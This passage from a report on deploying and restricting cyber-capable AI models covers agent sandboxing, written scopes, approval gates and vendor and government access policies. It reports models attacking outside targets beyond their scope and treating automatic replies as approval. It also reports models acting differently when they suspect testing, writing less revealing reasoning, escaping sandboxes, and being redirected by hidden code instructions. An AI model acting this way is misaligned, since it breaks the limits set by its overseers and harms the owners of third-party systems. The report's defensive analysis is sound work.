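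Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes it spotted real mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that its surroundings are simulated, AISI's 29.2 per cent greatly overstates the danger. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting. Awareness of testing can also make a model look safer than it is. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw Astra express awareness of being tested in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting, so Apollo gave little weight to the low rates of misconduct it found.

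The first four rows of the table are good evidence that Astra is more careful than Sol in office and coding work, but a deployer shouldn't choose Astra because of those rows alone. AISI's result better reflects the situation of an agent with a hard hacking task and a route to the internet.

### Choosing the limits

The deployer should first ask whether the task needs a model that is good at building exploits. Many security tasks don't, and a weaker model is less able to get past a barrier if something goes wrong. If the task needs a strong model but no exploits, the deployer can use one whose safeguards still block exploit development.

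**Network and credentials.** OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to isolate security agents from sensitive production systems and the open internet, and to test the boundaries regularly. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. Similarly, an agent that only needs to read code shouldn't have a login that can change it.

Results from the strongest models raise doubts about how well such barriers will hold. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a December test on a well-protected simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while Sol never did. A successful run by the newer model typically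 cost $168 and took about 15 hours.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was there to respond, and a set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The result is still a good reason not to place such an agent on an office network and trust the internal barriers to contain it, although it doesn't show that the models could break into any well-defended company. A separate machine with no connection to the office network is safer. Set-up errors are also a risk, since professional testers misconfigured their own environments several times in 2026.

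Someone has to decide which actions an agent may take without approval. If the agent takes 400 actions a day and asks about each one, the reviewer will soon approve them without reading. It is better for the agent to ask only about the few that could do lasting damage, such as deleting data, using a new credential or contacting an outside system.

OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, can have a second model review risky commands before they run, and OpenAI encourages Daybreak customers to use this instead of giving the agent full access. In OpenAI's office tests, telling Sol when it must ask for permission cut its unauthorised transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent. With such instructions, Astra's overall rate of unintended outcomes fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent, so models that are already careful may gain less.

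Having an agent ask for permission doesn't help if it can proceed without a person's approval. In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked for permission before attacking and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The software around the agent should therefore block the action until a named person has approved it.

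**Written scope.** The agent needs a list of what it may touch, what it may do there and what is forbidden. AISI found that this makes a big difference. In the results that OpenAI published with Astra, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. (The first figure is 12 per cent, well below AISI's later 29.2 per cent, presumably because the scenarios or the counting changed.)

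Two attacks in 500 runs is still too many to rely on a scope alone. At that rate, someone who ran the agent 500 times would have about an 87 per cent chance of at least one attack (1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰). AISI chose unusually hard tasks, so attacks should be rarer in everyday work, but a firewall that enforces the same list is still worth adding because it takes little effort.

**Monitoring.** OpenAI monitors all of Astra's external work with tools for signs of misconduct. It found that Astra's written reasoning contains less incriminating information than earlier models' reasoning did, which makes misconduct harder to spot. Deployers should keep their own record of what the agent does and have an alarm that can stop it during a run. AISI had no such monitoring in July and is adding it.

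### Reviewing Cardbox and attacking it

Suppose Cardbox's maker wants an agent to search the program's source code for flaws, and the town library's security firm wants an agent to test the library's computers.

| Choice | Reviewing the source code | Testing the library's computers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | A public model that can search source code, such as Opus 5 | A model with vetted access |
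| Exploit development | Blocked | Allowed for Cardbox |
| Network | None for the agent's tools | Only the machines under test |
| Credentials | A read-only copy of the code | One temporary test account |
| Human approval | Before any fix enters the real program | Before each exploit runs and before any move to another machine |
| Written scope | Find flaws and suggest fixes | Named machines, agreed hours, no contact with staff, no copying of members' data |

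The maker loses little by stopping the agent from writing exploits, since it can fix the missing length check without an exploit. If a flaw is hard to fix and the maker needs to know how serious it is, the maker can pass it to a vetted team.

The reviewing agent will read code from outside contributors, one of whom might hide an instruction in the code to send the source code elsewhere. Without network access, the agent can't do this. A hidden instruction could still make it leave a flaw out of its report, so the maker shouldn't treat a clean report as proof that the code is safe.

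The security firm can lower its risk by splitting the job. One agent builds the exploit on a copy of Cardbox with invented members, on a machine that can't connect to the library. A tester reads the exploit and runs it against the real computers, or lets a second agent run it under the limits in the table. The agent that needs hundreds of attempts then never has access to a live system.

The firm should list the library's machines by network address as well as by name. Irregular's test went wrong because a name led to somebody else's website. The scope should also cover passwords the agent finds during the test. If a librarian has saved a login for the town hall's network, the agent may report it but not use it, and the firewall should block access to that network in any case.

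Live testing will still be the riskier job, because an exploit can crash the librarian's machine even when the agent follows every rule. The firm should arrange to test while the library is closed and make sure someone there can restore the system.

### Whether specialised models keep to scope better

OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Cyber suggest that security models can refuse less without being more dangerous as agents. International Business Times reports that, without deployment safety instructions, the model went out of bounds in 0.07 per cent of graded runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Training plausibly helped, because a model that practises authorised testing can learn that every job has limits, while one that mostly learns to refuse gets less practice at working within them.

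But both of these are specialised models, so the comparison shows only that OpenAI's newer security model did better than its older one. To show that security models keep to scope better than general ones, OpenAI would have to publish the rate on the same test for Astra, the general model underneath GPT-6 Cyber. Some or all of GPT-6 Cyber's improvement could also come from Astra.

The test may also resemble the training. According to The Vanguard USA, GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation that mimicked the Hugging Face breach. Training on a past failure is sensible, but if the graded runs were similar to the simulation, a low rate shows mainly that the model learned to avoid that failure. In AISI's simulation, the closest outside check, Astra did worse than Sol despite doing better in OpenAI's tests. It is therefore risky to assume that GPT-6 Cyber's 0.07 per cent rate would hold in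 an unfamiliar situation.

Even if it did, a firm with 1,000 runs a month would have about a 50 per cent chance of at least one violation a month with GPT-6 Cyber (1 − 0.9993¹⁰⁰⁰), and would see about 55 a month with GPT-5.6-Cyber. The firm could investigate every violation by GPT-6 Cyber, which would be hard with GPT-5.6-Cyber. It would still need the firewall, because a single violation could be a break-in at another company.

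## Deciding how widely to offer capable models

Only the vendor can decide how many security firms have a capable agent, though each firm can restrict what its own agent can access. The vendor could offer the model to a few chosen partners, to any defender it can verify, to everyone but with the riskiest tasks blocked, or to everyone with few or no restrictions. Supporters of these policies disagree mainly about how soon attackers will get similar tools elsewhere and how much defenders can fix before then.

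### The case for each policy

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a few partners. In the announcement, which Willison quotes, the company expected abilities like the model's to spread soon, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". It wanted the organisations behind the most widely used software to search that software first, because fixing a flaw there protects people who will never use the model. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the work and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Anthropic hoped to eventually offer models of this class widely, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try those safeguards first on a less risky Opus model.

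OpenAI argued for verifying defenders in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan it published the same month. It expects criminals to adopt whatever tools exist, and thinks mid-tier models already help them. It argues that the best response is to equip defenders faster than attackers can adapt, and that a small circle of large companies can't do this alone because hospitals, water utilities and school districts also have weak systems. OpenAI also rejects unrestricted release. Under its plan, more powerful or permissive models come with stricter vetting and monitoring, and OpenAI can reduce or remove a user's access later. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, objected more bluntly to Anthropic's approach, saying "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

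Anthropic adopted the third policy with Fable 5 in June. Most people want a capable model for work unrelated to hacking, and withholding it because of that one ability would deny them all the others. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that no vendor can currently prevent every jailbreak. The company aims to ensure that most jailbreaks unlock very little, that a universal one takes substantial resources to develop, and that its monitoring catches whoever uses one. It argues that these layers reduce Fable 5's risks to roughly those of models already on sale.

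In *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, published by Help Net Security, Jaya Baloo argues against restricting access to capable models. She is chief operating officer and chief information security officer at Aisle, which sells security tools, so she has a commercial interest. She mainly argues that offensive and defensive skill can't be separated, because a team needs to know how an attacker would use a flaw to judge how urgently to fix it. She thinks policymakers should ask whether a tool helps defenders as a whole more than it helps attackers, rather than whether it could help an attacker, since most security tools could.

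A developer makes a model as widely available as possible by publishing its weights, as the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI do. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the benefits are that users can run the model privately, adapt it, pay only for computing power, and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw. Baloo calls open-weight models both an insurance policy for defenders and a gift to attackers.

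### How Anthropic and OpenAI moved

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | | Starts a pilot for verified defenders |
| April | Gives Mythos Preview to chosen partners | Adds GPT-5.4-Cyber for its most thoroughly vetted users |
| June | Releases Fable 5 to everyone with exploit work blocked; gives Mythos 5 to partners | |
| August | | Replaces its access levels with Daybreak Blue and Red |
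| September | Loosens the blocks with Fable 5.1 | Releases GPT-6 Astra with exploit work blocked |
| October | Lets verified defenders apply for Mythos 5.1 | |
| November | | Gives GPT-6 Cyber to a few approved organisations first |

In April about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview, according to Axios, while OpenAI planned to give thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams access to a weaker product. The ordinary GPT-5.4 had exploited only about a third as many ExploitGym flaws as Mythos Preview, so OpenAI was taking a smaller risk with each person it approved. It still started with a limited group of vetted vendors, organisations and researchers.

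By the end of the year, both companies were verifying defenders for some models and blocking exploit work on others. Anthropic had widened access as its classifiers improved. OpenAI said thousands of security professionals were using Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA, but it had tightened the terms for its strongest model. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) connects the new guardrails to the summer's sandbox escapes. The companies' policies seem to have depended at least as much on each model's capabilities as on the principles the companies announced in April.

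### Whether restrictions slow attackers or defenders

Baloo also gives the case for restricting access. She worries less about states than about the many unskilled people a capable model could help. Restrictions won't stop the most determined attackers, but they can make attacks harder and reduce the number of people who can quickly turn a new technique into an attack.

She thinks this fails in practice because defenders start at a disadvantage. Security teams lack time, staff and money, and unlike attackers, they have to get purchases approved. A restriction that only inconveniences a criminal could therefore leave a small hospital without the tool.

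Some people with no product at stake favour restrictions. Willison wasn't a Glasswing partner, so he lost access under Anthropic's policy, but he called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". AISI points out that a developer who publishes weights permanently gives up monitoring, classifiers and bans. Training a model to refuse is little help, because people with the weights can often reverse it. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times. The independent researchers who complained about Fable 5 and Daybreak Blue take the other side. They have good evidence that the restrictions interrupt real work, but they can't see how many attackers the restrictions stop.

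Whether restricting access is worthwhile depends on the task. Attackers can already use many models to find flaws, so blocking that work on one more model mostly hurts defenders. In the Amazon case, Anthropic found that GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5.

Complete exploits for hardened software are much harder to get elsewhere. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not refuse to help with exploit development, and it did better than any earlier open-weight model. But it couldn't complete the hardest levels of ExploitBench and was far behind the leading US models, which averaged 76.2 per cent. An attacker without access to those models therefore lacks a useful capability.

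That supports blocking exploit development while allowing searches for flaws, as Anthropic now does. Baloo's point about overstretched teams applies less to exploits, because a hospital with two IT staff mostly needs someone to install patches. Small penetration-testing firms and independent researchers lose the most from this block, and a vendor can help by approving more of them.

### What older controls suggest

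Baloo compares gating to the "Crypto Wars" of the 1990s, when the US government restricted exports of strong encryption. She says the restrictions mainly delayed defenders. The restrictions also did damage long after the government relaxed them, because American companies had built deliberately weak encryption into products for foreign customers and much software still supported it. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could force some supposedly secure web connections to use the weak version.

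The comparison with encryption has limits. Encryption protects the person who uses it, while an exploit is used to break into a system. Encryption was also harder to restrict, because anyone outside the United States who understood the published mathematics could write the software. Few organisations can train a frontier model, and a hosted model stays on computers its vendor controls, so restrictions on it are easier to enforce. The comparison is closer for open-weight models, because anyone can copy the weights.

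Export controls on intrusion software are a closer comparison. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement between more than 40 countries on exports of weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2013 its members added certain tools for breaking into computers. Researchers objected that the wording could cover ordinary work, such as sending details of a flaw to a foreign software maker, and in 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response. Baloo remembers having to explain to officials that vulnerability research is defensive work. The members' mistake was to write a broad rule and make exceptions for defenders years later. Anthropic did much the same with Fable 5's classifiers, though it began to narrow them within months.

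Governments also have to decide whether to share dangerous knowledge. When a US agency finds a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw secret for intelligence work. Baloo likes this process because it compares the benefits of disclosure and secrecy instead of asking only whether the flaw is dangerous. A vendor could make release decisions the same way, with representatives of defenders, likely victims and the company taking part.

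Disclosing a flaw lets its maker fix it, and the danger shrinks as owners install the patch. But releasing a model gives people a tool that can attack thousands of different flaws, and no single patch can undo that. A vendor that keeps a model back still has to protect it from theft, because secret tools can leak. The WannaCry worm of 2017, for example, spread with an exploit that had leaked a month earlier and that security experts widely attribute to the US National Security Agency (NSA).

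### How long a head start lasts

A vendor that restricts its model gives defenders a head start, which lasts until attackers can get an equally good model without safeguards. AISI estimated how long the head start lasts by comparing two open-weight models with older closed ones. It used 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated networks such as *The Last Ones*.

| Open-weight model | Short tasks | *The Last Ones* |
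| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, about 4 months older | Level with Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

From these results, AISI concluded that leading open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro falls outside that range on *The Last Ones*, where it did worse than a model released seven months earlier that wasn't the best of its time. The estimate therefore describes the best open-weight model better than it describes the two together. The best model is the right one to use for judging risk, since attackers can choose which model to download.

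The estimate is less reliable for exploit development because the short tasks also cover cryptography, web attacks and reverse engineering. AISI also warns that it can't predict from the results whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If the same lag applied, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Kimi K3's weak results on exploits don't rule that out, because Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights at the end of July, slightly less than four months after the Mythos announcement. With the same lag, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September, between January and April 2027.

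Attackers may also be able to afford more attempts once they have an open-weight model. A long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though each run got less far.

Defenders who get access later have a shorter head start over attackers. Glasswing's first partners could use Mythos Preview from April, but a small security firm couldn't apply for a Mythos model until October. By then, on AISI's estimate, attackers might already have had an open-weight equivalent of the April model. This delay is the best argument for OpenAI's policy over Anthropic's original one, provided that the vendor can vet people quickly.

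Some argue for a smaller group because wide access could end the head start early. OpenAI's action plan lists among the dangers theft of the model's weights and distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers. More users mean more accounts that someone could misuse for distillation. Even so, OpenAI argued in October, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, that defenders have only a "brief period" of advantage and should make the most of it.

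### Whether defenders can finish in time

In an invented example, defenders use a restricted model to find 10,000 serious flaws, and software makers fix 1,500 a month. After four months, the low end of AISI's estimate, they have fixed 6,000, and 40 per cent of the flaws are still open. After seven months, the high end, they have had time to fix all of them.

If owners take two months to install each fix, only the first two months' fixes are in place after four months, and the picture is much worse:

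| Length of head start | Flaws without a fix | Flaws without an installed fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| 7 months | 0 | 2,500 |

The order of the fixes also matters. If 3,000 of the flaws are easy to exploit and the makers fix those first, they will finish in two months, and owners will have installed the fixes by the end of the fourth month. A model that builds exploits could help to identify those 3,000. But defenders will keep finding new flaws. With 500 more each month, a total of 3,000 flaws would still lack a fix after seven months.

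Real figures are less encouraging than the example. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reports on Patch the Planet, a project OpenAI runs with the security company Trail of Bits to help open-source maintainers. On 25 October it had 1,995 findings in 68 projects. The team had written 679 patches, and maintainers had accepted 466, or roughly 115 a month since OpenAI announced the project in June. At that rate, the other 1,529 findings would take about 13 more months, even if nobody found anything new. Some findings may not be serious, and the pace may increase as the project matures.

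Patching faster can introduce new faults. Trail of Bits reviewed more than 130 proposed changes that maintainers had accepted and found that 21 broke or slowed something that used to work. None of the 21 broke a security protection, but owners who have seen a patch break a working system have a reason to wait before installing the next one.

Small, well-run efforts to find and fix flaws can finish in time. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, used the company's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have published fixes. Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, used the models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software, and researchers tested every finding on real systems. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it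 had observed.

Defenders can use a head start for more than patching. In December, after GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the centre also advised them to cut internet access for systems that don't need it, keep tested backups and take offline any old system they can't patch or monitor. These steps also help against flaws that nobody has found yet, so they are a better use of a short head start than trying to patch everything.

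### Why Fable 5 went offline in June

The clearest case of a government overruling a vendor's release decision began on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, when Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any foreign person could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

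The government's reasons are harder to establish. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood from officials that they had learned of a jailbreak, which it later traced to the Amazon report. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied the decision was based on a phone call, and wouldn't confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. The jailbreak is the best-supported explanation, but the detailed account of it comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play it down.

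The Commerce Department reversed the order in stages. On 26 June it allowed Mythos 5 again for the organisations on an attached list (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). By 30 June Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the reported technique, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls. In his statement, he cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach the wrong people (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, about 18 days after switching it off.

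Anthropic objected that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if every vendor were held to the same standard. The objection is strong, because every vendor's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks and weaker models could produce the same results. The government could reply that it had only a few days to find out whether the jailbreak would unlock more. That might justify a short pause, but it doesn't explain why the order covered every foreigner and no American, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak.

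The order's legal basis is also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to all foreign nationals. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it. But people who use Fable 5 only receive answers to their prompts and never see the model's weights. The same bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could argue that distillation lets users copy the model through its answers. But according to the essay, the rules don't treat sharing a compiled program as exporting its source code, even though experts can partly reconstruct that code from the program.

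Members of Congress wrote to Lutnick about the order on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), which Rep. Liccardo's office published, they said the order seemed to be a significant new use of export controls and raised questions for the whole industry. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June.

The order hurt some of the defenders it was presumably meant to protect. Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, while attackers could still use every other model on the market. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for partners outside the approved group.

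### What governments require and what they test

Ten days before the Fable order, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that set up a much gentler process. The NSA director uses classified tests to decide which models have advanced enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and can choose those partners together with officials. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

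Participation is voluntary, and the order says that this part of it does not authorise a compulsory licence for new models. But Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the process. After the Fable order, a developer could reasonably doubt how voluntary participation is. Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, and staff to help with testing.

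To address the patching problem, the order also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with other agencies, the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate searches for flaws and decide which patches should go out first. If it works, it could stop several teams from reporting the same flaw to one overworked maintainer.

The law is stricter about how developers prepare for risks than about whether they release a model. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. California requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. Neither law requires developers to get permission before each release. Under US federal law, breaking into a computer is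 a crime whatever tool the attacker uses, and the executive order directs prosecutors to prioritize cases involving AI.

Government testers have influence but little formal power. CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June update and, according to Anthropic, found both versions extremely strong. AISI's results often lead to official warnings. *'Act now'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber less than five months later. In December, the National Cyber Security Centre said the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations", Help Net Security reported.

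Both companies have asked for firmer rules. Anthropic wants a law that lets the government block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed making CAISI the main federal body for frontier AI safety. In October, OpenAI called on governments to require developers, and the companies that host and deploy models, to secure their systems. Clear rules would also help both companies commercially, since they could plan around them and a sudden letter like the one in June would be less likely. Kessler told Congress he didn't think more regulation meant more national security.

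### Who should choose the defenders

Under either company's programme, private managers decide which hospitals, banks and governments get the best tools first. This is practical because the vendor knows what its model can do, sees how people use it and can withdraw an account within minutes. But the vendor also has to please its customers, and a defender it turns down may have nobody else to ask.

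OpenAI criticised picking winners but can't avoid it. Its *Daybreak for frontline defenders* describes a $1 billion subsidy from the company that starts with the United States and prioritises groups such as water systems, electric grid operators and community banks. Abroad, OpenAI has given its cyber models to NATO, ENISA, Ukraine's digital ministry and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. These are sensible choices for an American company, but defenders in countries outside these alliances probably have a much weaker claim to its help.

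Government selection isn't automatically fairer. When Commerce chose who could use Mythos 5 in late June, it sent Anthropic a list, and everyone else remained without access. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that major policies are increasingly set in private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. The decision involved fewer agencies than the procedure for disclosing a single software flaw, and Kessler said it hadn't needed the formal approval from other departments that an export licence does.

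Baloo advises security chiefs to treat dependence on a few AI vendors as a risk in itself, and what happened in June proved her right. A German company that had built its code reviews around Fable 5 would have lost access to the model overnight because of a dispute it had no part in. An open-weight model would have kept working, so such a company has good reason to keep one as a backup for defensive tasks. The same advantage is a much weaker reason for a developer to publish a model that builds exploits as well as Mythos 5 does, because attackers could also keep that model forever.

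Vendors can run the checks, but governments should set the criteria openly, and an applicant who fails should be told why and be able to appeal to someone outside the company. The industry's own promises are vaguer. *Collective cyberdefense*, an open letter from OpenAI that Anthropic and Google also signed, calls on AI developers to provide "responsible model access", especially for critical services with few resources. That phrase leaves each developer free to decide who qualifies.
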